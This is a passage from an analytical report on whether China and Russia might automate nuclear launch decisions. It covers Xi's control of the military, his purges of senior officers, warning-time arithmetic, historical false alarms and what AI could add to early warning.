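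One of the fullest public studies of the system is a March 2024 report by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank. According to The Washington Times (2024), the institute worked from Chinese documents, declassified American intelligence and commercial satellite images. The report describes a "Supreme Command", headed by Xi, inside the commission's Joint Operations Command Center in Beijing. This body picks the targets, and the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, generally only advises on them. Six alert levels run from standing readiness to a formal order to fire. China's regional theatre commands, which run conventional operations, are probably not in the nuclear chain of command, so an order would go from Beijing to the Rocket Force and down to its launch brigades. The Rocket Force had 22 of these brigades in 2005 and 39 in 2020, though some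 have only conventional missiles.

The institute could not confirm that the theatre commands are excluded, and it found China's doctrine on nuclear use opaque. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but the institute thinks it might treat a conventional attack on its nuclear stockpile as grounds for nuclear retaliation. The biggest gap in the evidence is who could order a launch if Xi were dead. China has built at least two other nuclear command centres, in the provinces of Shanxi and Hubei. The institute reasonably infers from such hardened sites that Beijing has plans to keep governing and commanding during a nuclear war, but the sites do not show who would have the authority to launch.

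China has also traditionally kept its warheads away from its missiles. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) describes this as the likely arrangement for nearly all of them, and the Aerospace Studies Institute places the central store in Taibai County, Shaanxi province. Before a launch, people would have to take the warheads out of storage, move them and fit them to missiles. As long as China stores most of its warheads this way, no computer system could launch most of its arsenal by itself.

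This obstacle is probably shrinking. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. It also counted over 600 "operational" warheads in mid-2024, a figure that *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* could reproduce only by assigning warheads to a significant number of China's new silos. Automated launch requires missiles with warheads already fitted, but so does any fast launch ordered by a human, including launch on warning, which China appears to be moving towards. Higher readiness is therefore weak evidence that China plans to automate the decision.

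### The argument from control

Singer's case about China can be set out in three steps:

1. The Party requires its chairman to command the use of force personally.
2. A launch machine would hold power outside the chairman's hands.
3. So the Party will refuse to build one.

The first step has plenty of support. Major units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) have a political commissar who shares authority with the commander, an arrangement meant to stop any officer from commanding troops independently of the Party. Singer sees the same concern for control in China's military AI programmes, which he thinks aim to let Beijing direct operations more closely. He argues that Chinese leaders want machines that follow human orders, specifically the general secretary's. He adds that nuclear decisions do not appear among thousands of PLA requests for AI products, and that Xi agreed with President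 Biden in 2024 to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons.

The second step is much weaker, because it holds only while Xi is alive and in contact with his forces. Once he is dead, he has no power to lose, and a machine that carries out his instructions may be the closest he can come to keeping control. He could set its conditions himself, switch it on in a crisis and switch it off afterwards.

Singer could reply that a machine can't confirm that the chairman is dead. Like Perimeter, it would have to rely on sensors and lost communications, and a mistaken launch while he was alive would be a total loss of control. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. Xi's choice would then depend on how reliable he thought the machine was and how much he feared decapitation, as well as on the Party's principles.

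Xi would also depend on the people who maintain the system. He can't read the code or inspect the sensors himself, and these engineers and officers would know how to activate, disable or fool it. Some of the power he took from his generals would pass to technicians. This supports the second step, and it would still apply if the system were perfectly reliable.

Another weakness in the argument is that the Party and Xi have different interests. The Party presumably wants to outlive him. If an attack killed him, the Party would need a new leader who could decide whether to retaliate and perhaps negotiate an end to the war. A machine that had already launched would take those choices away. Xi has more personal reasons to be wary of successors, since anyone he equips to take over during a war might try to replace him in peacetime. Both have good reasons to reject a machine that could launch while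 he is in charge, but the Party has stronger reasons than he does to reject one that could launch after his death.

Party control makes an always-on automated launch system very unlikely in China. It is less of an obstacle to a system that Xi would turn on only in a severe crisis, which is how Soviet designers intended theirs to work.

### The argument from distrust

In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) make the opposite argument about governments in general. They argue that a government might automate its nuclear forces to keep control in the hands of a few trusted agents. They think this could especially attract a regime that fears a coup or other interference by its military elite.

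Chris McGuire makes a similar argument about Russia on ChinaTalk. He says Russia is the only country with an automated decision system, and that it has one because its leaders "don't trust their people to use the weapon" and have a less professional military than the United States. He says American presidents can be confident that their forces will obey, because crews train extensively for a launch order and the government has planned for a decapitation strike. He therefore thinks removing people from the American decision would add a lot of risk for little benefit.

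McGuire may be explaining a fully automated system that Russia doesn't have. The best evidence on Perimeter suggests that officers in a bunker still decide whether to launch. If so, Soviet leaders distrusted their military enough to build an elaborate backup, but still trusted a few officers with the launch decision. That fits the idea of keeping control among a few trusted agents, but it doesn't show that distrust led Moscow to remove people altogether.

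A leader who distrusts his officers may fear that they will refuse to fire when ordered, fire without an order, or turn on him. Horowitz and colleagues discuss what the political scientist Scott Sagan called the "always-never dilemma", in which a nuclear force must always be ready to launch on command but never launch without authority. Automation helps most when officers refuse to fire. It does much less to prevent unauthorised launches, and locks and separate storage work better for that. In a coup, concentrated control would protect the leader until the plotters captured the control room, which would give them the entire arsenal.

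China's history suggests that its leaders worried more about officers launching without permission than about officers refusing to launch. Storing warheads apart from missiles puts more people between the leader and the weapon, but it also slows retaliation. China's small arsenal, its plan to absorb an attack before responding and its long lack of technology to do much else could also explain this arrangement. Even so, Beijing accepted the delay for decades under a system that gave it tight control. Anyone who expects distrust of officers to push China towards automated launch needs to explain why that distrust would no longer favour keeping more people involved. The best explanation is probably the new silos, because missiles that are ready to fire give a leader less physical protection against his own officers.

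A suspicious ruler may not trust the machine either. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better, and lost confidence in it faster than in humans when it made mistakes. But once people believe in a system, they can trust it too much, a tendency called automation bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing, and army investigators found that excessive trust in the automation was a factor. A leader could similarly resist an automated launch system for years, then stop questioning it once he had one.

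### Carrying the leader's orders or replacing him

Horowitz and colleagues make their point about trusted agents while discussing uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles, such as drones and torpedoes. These would let a leader bypass a bomber crew that might refuse to fly, but he or his agents would still decide whether to attack. The argument from distrust is strongest for this kind of automation, which carries out the leadership's orders. Extending it to automated launch requires a further argument, because a machine would then make the decision instead of the leadership.

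A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Xi sends a launch order through six officers in turn, each of whom is 95 per cent likely to pass it on. The calculation assumes that their choices are independent and the equipment always works.

| How the order travels | Officers who could stop it | Chance that it gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Through the full chain | 6 | 74% |
| By a direct link to the launch brigade | 2 | 90% |
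| By a direct link to the missile | 0 | 100% |

In every row, Xi decides whether to launch, and he can eliminate the risk of disobedience without automating any part of that decision. If he is dead, the chance of a launch is zero in every row because there is no order to carry out. Distrust of officers is therefore enough to explain direct links and missiles without crews. To explain automated launch, an analyst also has to show that the leader expects to be unable to give the order and will not let anyone else give it for him.

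Singer's argument is also compatible with automation that transmits orders. A chairman who wants personal command would welcome a network that lets him reach a missile brigade directly. The Washington Times mentions new fibre-optic links and satellites in China's command system, but these purchases don't show that China is moving towards automated launch, because we would expect them equally if the sceptical view were right.

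Direct links are still risky. Each officer in the chain could also stop an order that was fake, mistaken or insane, and in the example a direct link to the missile removes all six officers. If an intruder faked an order from Xi, nobody would be left to question it. A state could greatly increase its nuclear risk this way while keeping its promise that a human makes the decision.

### If the leader expects to be killed or cut off

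Taken literally, the argument from control implies that a threatened chairman would concentrate on staying alive and in contact. He would build deeper bunkers, more command posts and more links between them, and would accept some risk that no retaliation follows his death. The argument from distrust implies instead that he would worry about surviving officers hesitating, refusing or making peace, and would look for a way to retaliate without them.

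China's actions match the first forecast. According to The Washington Times, its hardened underground sites are growing in number and size. But almost any government would build such sites first, including one that planned to add an automated launch system later. Bunkers also help only if someone with launch authority survives inside them. The chairman therefore has three basic ways to arrange retaliation after his death.

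| Arrangement | Main risk while he is alive | Main risk after his death |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-delegation to officers | They launch without him or use their authority against him | They refuse, or die in the same attack |
| A protected successor | The successor becomes a rival | The enemy finds the bunker, or the forces reject the successor's orders |
| Automated launch | A false signal and a broken link set it off | The enemy disables or deceives it, and nobody can call it off |

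Pre-delegation suits China least because it would give launch authority to the people the Party tries hardest to control. There is no public evidence that Beijing has done it. A machine has a political advantage over them because it has no ambitions and can't join a faction.

A protected successor would be better than an automated system for almost everyone, except perhaps Xi. A person can find out what has happened, wait, and decide whether firing would achieve anything. A successor is also available in a surprise attack, when a machine that the leader activates only in a crisis would still be switched off. Leaving the machine on all the time would fix that, but would expose China to a constant risk of mistaken launch. The main objection to a successor is the political risk to Xi. He could reduce it by keeping the choice secret or by dividing the authority among several people in different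 places, though the missile crews would have to know whose orders to accept.

The leader could also leave written instructions. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort", which tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Such a letter can pass on a dead leader's wishes without a machine, but the leader must still trust the commander to carry them out.

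Automated launch would appeal to a Chinese leader only if he believed that an enemy could kill or isolate him, that no successor was both safe and reliable, that his officers would not retaliate, and that the machine would work. Each belief is possible, and some would probably come together, since a leader who distrusts his officers is likely to distrust potential successors too. But distrusting people wouldn't in itself lead him to trust a machine, and a suspicious ruler may find that belief the hardest of the four to accept.

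### What the purges of senior officers show

There is now little doubt that Xi distrusts his generals. On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department (Mansoori, *What's Behind Xi Jinping's Purges?*, 2026). Zhang was the most senior officer in uniform and supposedly Xi's closest military ally. According to ISDP's *Command without Trust* (2026), only one other sitting vice-chairman had been removed since the Cultural Revolution ended in 1976.

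The two men lost their seats on the state commission on 28 August. That left two of the original seven members active (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). In September, Beijing expelled both men from the Party and the military over allegations of disloyalty and corruption (Ruberry, *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’*, 2026). Zhang Shengmin, who oversees military discipline, is now the commission's only member besides Xi. The Party promoted him to its Politburo on 29 October (ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*, 2026).

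The nuclear forces had their own purge earlier, in July 2023, when Xi replaced both the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force with men from other services. The Party expelled the new commander, Wang Houbin, in October 2025, so bringing in an outsider had evidently not solved the problem.

Sceptics can read all this as a sign that Xi will delegate nothing. The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* describes the commission as having become an extension of Xi's will. A ruler who won't share power with his oldest military ally seems unlikely to hand a nuclear launch decision to software. Saunders (2026), in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, examines the January purge in terms of how much autonomy Xi allows the PLA. Many scholars assume a tacit bargain in which the Party leaves the military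 some freedom to run its own affairs. If Xi is withdrawing from that bargain, he is taking back decisions the Party had left to the military.

The purges can also be read the opposite way. Xi has removed one group of generals after another and still finds disloyalty, so he may conclude that the problem is relying on generals at all, and look for ways to bypass them. Both readings fit the purges about equally well, so the purges alone don't show which is right.

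Xi seems to distrust his officers for reasons that may have little to do with whether they would obey a launch order. ISDP's *When Loyalty Becomes Liability* suggests, from the language of an official editorial, that Zhang Youxia's offence was political. He had fallen short in carrying out Xi's timelines, perhaps through informal decisions or gaps in reporting. The paper says the rumour that he leaked nuclear secrets to the United States is unsubstantiated. A leader with this complaint needs better information about what his officers are doing. He might well buy software to monitor them, but an automated launch system wouldn't help. The corruption charges are another reason to avoid such a system, because officers who take bribes on military contracts might buy one that doesn't work.

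Xi is also still appointing senior officers. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many senior posts in August 2026. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reports that by November observers had identified new theatre commanders from their insignia and seats at a meeting in Beijing. This looks more like a search for loyal officers than an attempt to do without them. The evidence is modest, because the theatre commands are probably outside the nuclear chain of command, and they need commanders whatever Xi plans for his missiles.

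Whatever Xi's motives, the purges have reduced the body with sole authority over nuclear weapons to two people. If an attack killed both, the Party would have to find a new chairman during a nuclear war or rely on secret arrangements that the officers in the bunkers would have to accept. This gives Xi a stronger reason to prepare a backup. He could solve much of the problem by filling the five empty seats and keeping some of the members away from Beijing. If he leaves the seats empty for years while buying equipment that lets missiles fire without crews, the case for the high-risk view will be stronger than it is now.

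The purges probably matter sooner for the advice Xi receives while he is alive. The Institute for the Study of War warns that they could leave him isolated or surrounded by sycophants, and so more likely to miscalculate. The Jamestown Foundation also thinks that China's work on early warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process the data that would inform a nuclear decision. Some Chinese experts are uneasy about this, including Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, who argued in April 2025 that putting AI into nuclear command systems would raise the risk of escalation. If a computer's warning looked wrong, an experienced general who knew the sensors might tell Xi, but an officer who had watched his predecessors disappear might keep quiet. Xi would then be relying on the machine, even though the decision was entirely his.

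## Do short warning times push launch decisions towards machines?

A leader who doubts a computer's warning needs time to question it, and a nuclear attack leaves very little. Some analysts argue that faster missiles will eventually leave people no time to decide, so governments will have to let machines launch for them. The time available can mostly be calculated, and it depends heavily on the leader's sensors. The need for a machine then depends on whether the leader must launch before the enemy's warheads land, and there are several ways to avoid that.

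### How long a leader has

Launch on warning means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any land. The time to decide is the incoming missiles' flight time minus the time needed to get an alarm to a command centre, check it, send the order and fire, and let the launched missiles fly clear of their bases.

Public figures exist for only some of these steps. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China's warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Bruce Blair estimated that American land-based missiles take two minutes from order to launch. The table adds invented figures of three minutes for checking and two for flying clear. In the last row, the defender has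 no satellites, so radar first detects the missile after 15 minutes, and the alarm takes another two. All figures in the table are in minutes.

| Attack | Flight time | Alarm arrives | Checking | Order and firing | Flying clear | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant missile, seen by satellite | 30 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 19 |
| Nearby missile, seen by satellite | 12 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
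| Distant missile, seen only by radar | 30 | 17 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The second row could describe a missile launched from a submarine off the coast. The Congressional Research Service gives a rough figure of 15 minutes for such a flight, which would leave the leader four minutes instead of one. The 19 minutes in the first row is generous. Analysts estimate that an American president would have less than 10 minutes to decide during a 30-minute attack. If launching the missiles and getting them clear takes four minutes, the alarms, conferences and briefings must take more than 16.

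Ryabikhin writes that satellites pinpoint a launch only about a minute earlier than radar does, which would make the first and third rows almost the same. That may be true of a missile fired from a submarine near the radar, but it can't be true of one fired from an American silo, because the curve of the Earth hides the missile from the radar at first. A missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres climbs to about 1,300 kilometres, and a radar at the target can't detect it until it is roughly 3,700 kilometres away and has covered more than 60 per cent of the distance. A radar well forward of the target would detect it sooner, so 15 minutes is a reasonable guess.

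Podvig attributes the small benefit of Soviet warning satellites to the lack of forward radars. His reasoning is probably that leaders who would not launch on a satellite alarm alone had to wait for radar anyway. In the table, the radar report arrives at minute 17 and the leader must give his order by minute 26. The satellite alarm lets him gather his advisers in the meantime, but waiting for radar leaves him only nine minutes to act on both reports.

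### Boost-glide weapons

A boost-glide weapon launches on a rocket, like a ballistic missile, then separates and manoeuvres as it glides through the upper atmosphere. A common claim is that these weapons cut decision time to less than ten minutes.

A defender with only radar would have even less warning. A glider at an altitude of 50 kilometres stays below the radar's horizon until it is about 800 kilometres away. At five kilometres a second, it would arrive in under three minutes. Sending an order, firing and flying clear take four minutes in the table, so the leader would have no time to decide.

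The claim is much weaker for a defender with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of the rocket whatever it is carrying. Reuters' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024) describes American sensors that can detect a ballistic missile launch anywhere on the planet within seconds, even that of a small, unsophisticated Scud. If a glider takes 30 minutes to arrive, a leader willing to act on satellites alone still has his 19 minutes. Some single-digit estimates probably result from short range. A weapon fired from 2,000 kilometres away might arrive in about 12 minutes whether it glides or not.

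Gliders cause the most trouble for a leader who wants radar to confirm a satellite warning, because the confirmation comes too late to be useful. Satellites can detect the launch, but they cannot show where a manoeuvring weapon will land or whether its warhead is nuclear. The leader then has to rely on the satellites alone or wait for the impact.

Cruise missiles and stealth bombers give off much less heat than a large rocket, so they are harder to detect by heat. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, find that Chinese military researchers mostly discuss detecting them for air and missile defence rather than as a trigger for a nuclear launch.

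Leaders may also act on the single-digit claim without checking it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz notes that a state's behaviour depends on how fast it thinks war has become, not on how fast war really is.

### What Russia can see

Russia's warning system was in poor condition for years after the Soviet collapse. Several radars were no longer on Russian territory, and by the end of 2014 only three old satellites were left. According to press reports that Ryabikhin cites, one had malfunctioned and the other two provided coverage for only a few hours a day. Russia has since built new Voronezh radars on its own soil and begun launching replacement satellites. Ryabikhin was writing in 2019, so his account doesn't show how well those satellites work now.

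The gap in Russia's satellite coverage is a rough test of the idea that short warning leads to automated launch. In 2014 Russia had almost no ability to detect missile launches from space, and its relations with the West were collapsing over Ukraine. It repaired its sensors to gain warning time. There is no public evidence that it also automated the launch decision, though a secret system could have escaped notice.

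A warning system that relies on radars alone is also easier to blind. Postol (2022), in *Route to Armageddon*, uses the example of the American Starfish test of July 1962, a 1.4-megaton explosion about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. A radar would detect nothing in the sky behind such an explosion for tens of minutes, so an attacker could set one off to hide incoming missiles. But the explosion would itself be a strong sign of attack, which a leader could count as evidence if he was prepared to wait for it.

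Russia seems to have automated much of the assessment of warnings. Its warning system assigns threat levels automatically, according to Ryabikhin. The early satellite system had a visual channel that let operators see the picture themselves, but the designers later removed it. They argued that highly qualified specialists had written and tested the algorithm, while operators had less training and could be swayed by emotion. Ryabikhin insists that the process is impossible without people, but their role is now to object to the machine's conclusion, which they can do by arguing through a separate channel that a warning is wrong and should go no further.

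Short warning times matter more if Russia has moved to launch on warning, as its 2020 and 2024 doctrines suggest it might have. Podvig says Russia has the technical ability to do this, though it is unclear whether its procedures have changed. He also points out that the doctrine does not explicitly require the incoming attack to be nuclear. A large conventional missile attack might therefore qualify, and the leadership would have to judge its purpose within minutes.

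### China's early warning counterstrike

For decades China planned to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that China's sensors and command chain are better evidence of its change of doctrine than its growing number of warheads. This is sensible because a country can want more warheads for many reasons, but it needs quick warning of missiles mainly if it intends to respond quickly, whether by shooting them down, moving its own forces or firing back.

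The U.S. Department of Defense believes that China is working towards firing back. In its latest annual report, published in December 2025, it says that China probably made progress in 2024 on an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which is similar to launch on warning. Its evidence comes from three parts of the system:

- In 2024 and early 2025 China launched two more satellites that probably carry infrared sensors for detecting missile launches.
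- Large ground radars can detect incoming missiles thousands of kilometres away, and could confirm and add to what the satellites report.
- China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled missiles. In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as a counterstrike would require.

The U.S. Department of Defense expects China to keep refining and practising this capability for the rest of the decade. There is good evidence that China wants the option of launching on warning, but it is less clear that this would be its normal response to an alarm. None of the evidence shows that a computer would give the order, because a human-ordered launch on warning would need the same satellites, radars and silos.

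The American military uses "dual phenomenology", a safeguard that requires two different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radar, to confirm an attack before the United States retaliates. China now has both kinds of sensor, but Richter and Tom think it probably lacks the rule. Chinese researchers are working on data fusion, which combines the readings of many sensors into one verdict, often with machine learning. Fusion can reduce the effect of a fault in one sensor, but it can also make it harder to tell which sensors support the verdict. An officer with minutes to act may accept a high-confidence verdict without checking what supports it.

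Their evidence is suggestive but thin, because they rely largely on technical papers, and engineers writing about detection algorithms have little reason to discuss who may authorise a launch. China might also keep such rules secret. Richter and Tom accept that nobody outside can judge this with high confidence, and they describe signs that would change their minds, such as separate assessments for each type of sensor. They also think China is unlikely to have an automated retaliation system. In 2021 a writer in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against building one.

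Sensor fusion can also save only limited time. It can shorten the checking step, but radar still can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Any fused assessment in the first few minutes must therefore rest mainly on satellite data, however many sensors the system uses.

### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a missed attack

A warning system can report an attack that isn't happening or miss one that is. Tuning it to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

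In 2018, Lora Saalman, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, analysed 904 Chinese technical texts on AI for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to Richter and Tom's summary, the Chinese authors worried mainly about missed attacks, unlike American military analysts. Richter and Tom see the same priority in the praise a Rocket Force research director won for removing security measures that slowed command and control. But they also cite Chinese studies from 2019 to 2021 on suppressing false alarms in warning satellites and surveillance systems, so Chinese engineers clearly know about false alarms, even if missed attacks worry them more.

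Simple arithmetic shows when that priority makes sense. Suppose that launching on a false alarm does damage *L*, and that launching early in a real attack saves *S* compared with waiting. Launching on warning is worthwhile only if the probability that the alarm is real is greater than *L* / (*L* + *S*). Launching early mainly saves the country's own missiles. It does not save the country's cities, because the enemy's missiles are already on their way. If starting a war by mistake is nine times as bad as losing those missiles, the leader should be more than 90 per cent sure before launching, and if it is 99 times as bad, more than 99 per cent sure.

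A state that might lose nearly all of its few missiles has a larger *S* and will accept less certainty. China was in that position for most of its nuclear history, so a fear of missing an attack is not irrational or evidence of recklessness. That fear should weaken as more of China's force could survive an attack.

The required certainty is hard to reach with one kind of sensor. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 crises, 100 involve a real attack. If satellites detect every attack but also raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other crises, about half of their alarms will be false. If radar has the same error rate and its errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm in only about one crisis, so an alarm from both will be about 99 per cent reliable. Much of this benefit disappears if both depend on software with a shared flaw.

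The right balance also depends on what the alarm triggers. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes an American doctrine for warning within a theatre of war that accepts some false warnings in return for more time to alert people. This is reasonable when troops respond by taking cover. A Chinese system prone to false alarms might be equally reasonable if it only sent mobile launchers out of their garrisons, but extremely dangerous if it launched missiles from silos.

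### What the Soviet and Russian false alarms show

Podvig's account of the 1983 alarm looks less like one man stopping a war than the popular version does. A computer algorithm reported one launch, then several more a few minutes later. The crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but the visual picture did not confirm the launches. Petrov knew that the system was new and unreliable, and he thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles. By the time he called the alarm false, it had apparently gone automatically to the General Staff.

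Podvig thinks other officers would probably have recognised the false alarm even without Petrov. There is no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the warning. If it had acted, its most serious step would have been to issue the preliminary command, which does not order a launch. Horowitz takes the more common view that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Podvig's version is more convincing because it accounts for the rest of the procedure, though nobody can know how Andropov would have behaved that night.

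On 25 January 1995, scientists in northern Norway launched a Black Brant XII research rocket towards the North Pole. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators, and the rocket was much larger than anything previously launched from the site. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to his commanders. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested source with knowledge of the events has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officers showed Yeltsin how the briefcase worked the day after the launch. No account claims that Yeltsin sent the preliminary command.

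An earlier, less famous alarm came closer to using up the available time. On 13 January 1978, a commander at a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran the combat computer in training mode while showing the system to a senior party official, without telling his superiors. The simulated attack from China set off a real alarm that reached the General Staff. Officers called it off about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. Under launch on warning, a leader would have had about three more minutes to give the order, after allowing the table's four minutes for firing and flying clear. The delay did little harm because Soviet procedure was to wait for explosions before launching.

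In all three cases people had time to discover the mistake because nobody had to fire before impact. They also expected the equipment to fail. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an alert order to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces, and only one obeyed it. Podvig thinks this distrust of the technology protected the Soviet Union. That suggests a more reliable system could be more dangerous in one respect, because officers who have seen hundreds of correct reports may be less willing to reject a wrong one.

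These cases are better evidence against launch on warning than against automation. A machine set to launch only after several nuclear explosions would not have launched in response to any of the three alarms, but one set to launch on the first warning probably would have in 1983. Its designers' decision not to wait would have caused that launch as much as their decision to leave out a human.

### Why short warning need not lead to automation

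The argument that short warning leads to automated launch depends on three claims: faster attacks leave leaders less time, leaders must launch before the attack lands, and people can't decide fast enough to do so. The second claim is the weak one, because a state that can retaliate after an attack doesn't have to launch before it lands.

The Soviet Union found several ways to avoid that. It hardened its silos and worked to ensure that missiles could launch even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. It also relied on mobile launchers, submarines and Perimeter. Pre-delegation is another option, though the Chinese Communist Party has strong reasons to dislike it.

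China has some of the same options. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched missile at its full range for the first time, over more than 7,200 kilometres. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) describes satellite images showing a large network of new military sites near the silo fields. If the launch pads there are for mobile launchers, they would give China more ways to survive an attack. The silos can fire quickly, but they could also help China survive an attack, because an attacker who doesn't know which ones are loaded must also use warheads on the empty ones.

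Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, draws on Chinese sources to argue that the size and shape of China's force have followed its leaders' judgments about who their main adversary is. On this reading, the build-up could be an attempt to have enough weapons left after an American attack, rather than a rush to parity with the United States. If it succeeds, Beijing will have less need to fire early.

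Short warning times may still encourage more limited automation. Suppose that better software saves three minutes in detecting an attack, checking the alarm and sending the order. The leader in the table's first row would then have 22 minutes instead of 19, and the leader in the second row would have four instead of one. The second leader would benefit more, because he had almost no time before. Horowitz similarly argues that faster detection by AI in early warning could "buy back time" for slower and more careful thought. Machines would do more of the detection, checking and communication so that a person could still make the decision. The benefit depends on the software being right, and a leader might still accept its output without using the extra minutes to question it.

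The argument for automated launch is strong in one situation, where a government insists on firing before impact and its leader would have a minute or less to decide. That is too little time for a meaningful decision, so the leader can either give a machine or a junior officer authority in advance or give up on firing before impact. But the machine would have to act on warning sensors alone, without waiting for explosions as Perimeter does, which would expose it to the kind of error that occurred in 1983. Soviet leaders chose to wait even though missiles could reach them within minutes.

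Horowitz argues that the less confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than states with more secure forces. He also argues that fear of losing a fast, AI-driven conventional war could push states towards launch on warning and pre-delegation, both of which leave the decision with people.

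Horowitz presents this as a theory and says there is too little evidence to test it yet. The theory's forecast for Russia is mixed. Russia's large and varied arsenal should make it confident, but it sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces, so it relies more on nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this could explain Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. For China, the theory suggests that the build-up should make automated launch less attractive over time, even as launch on warning increases the danger from false alarms.

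That forecast would change if China believed the United States could find its hidden forces. Horowitz describes how drones and AI might track mobile launchers and submarines, but doubts that this would make a disarming strike practical. An attacker would have to locate many launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and small underwater drones would struggle to follow submarines and report their positions in real time. Chinese planners may be less reassured, since their arsenal's survival would depend on those difficulties lasting. If they expected none of their weapons to survive a first strike, waiting would no longer protect their ability to retaliate, and the case for automated launch would be much stronger.

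## Are China and Russia technically able to automate nuclear decisions?

A government could automate nuclear launch without AI. The trigger that Soviet engineers designed for Perimeter needed only sensors, a test for lost communications and a fixed rule. Russia and China could almost certainly build something similar today. It is harder to say what AI would add to such a system, or whether either government could trust the result.

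### What AI would add to a simple trigger

A fixed rule works well when the event that triggers it is easy to define. Seismic sensors can recognise a nuclear explosion, and a computer can count explosions and start a launch after the fifth. It is much harder to write a rule for an attack that hasn't landed yet, or for conventional bombing that may be an attempt to kill the leadership. AI could in principle recognise such attacks from many weak signals, which would let a government automate its response to more situations. But mistakes are also most likely in these situations, because no single measurement can confirm what is happening.

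AI has more modest uses in decision support, such as picking a missile's heat out of the background, combining radar and satellite reports, or drafting options for a commander. These tasks need different kinds of AI, and a country may be good at one and poor at another. In a May 2026 interview in Texas National Security Review, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz says that a chatbot trained on the internet will not help anyone spot a Russian launch faster; that requires a specialised program and specialised data.

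### What each country had by 2022

In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues at CNA, an American research organisation, tried to establish for the US State Department what Russia and China had already automated. They searched sources in English, Russian and Mandarin and graded their findings on a scale used by American intelligence agencies, where "almost certainly" means a probability of 95 to 99 per cent, "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent, and "roughly even" means 45 to 55 per cent. They finished the survey in 2022, so it doesn't cover later developments.

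| Task | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Very likely adding AI to its warning radars | Roughly even chance of pursuing AI |
| Combining data into one picture | Almost certainly using AI | Almost certainly working on it |
| Advice to commanders | Almost certainly using AI, much of it probably simple | Very likely exploring AI to speed up command |
| Relaying launch orders | Almost certainly automated | Almost certainly automated for land-based missiles |

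The table makes both countries look more advanced than the evidence supports, partly because McDonnell and colleagues define AI very broadly. Their definition includes programs that follow fixed rules, such as the network the United States built in the 1950s to track Soviet bombers. They think Perimeter very likely uses this "classic AI" to combine sensor data so that launch orders can go out, but that doesn't establish whether the duty crew makes the final decision. Another Russian system, Signal-A, lets the General Staff retarget missiles remotely. The order contains the number of a stored plan, and equipment at the launcher selects the flight path within 10 to 15 seconds. Yarynich described Signal-A in 2003, long before the current wave of AI.

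Much of the Russian evidence concerns the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow, which uses AI to model political and military developments. Five entries in the survey cite the same Russian news article from January 2020, usually alongside an earlier CNA study. The centre also has a section that controls the nuclear forces, but McDonnell and colleagues found no evidence that this section uses AI.

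The Chinese evidence is weaker still on early warning. McDonnell and colleagues say in an endnote that they found no credible Chinese source showing that China was pursuing AI for early warning. They inferred a roughly even chance that it was from Chinese commentary on American spending, the PLA's general enthusiasm for AI, and China's past admissions that its early warning was weak.

### What newer evidence adds

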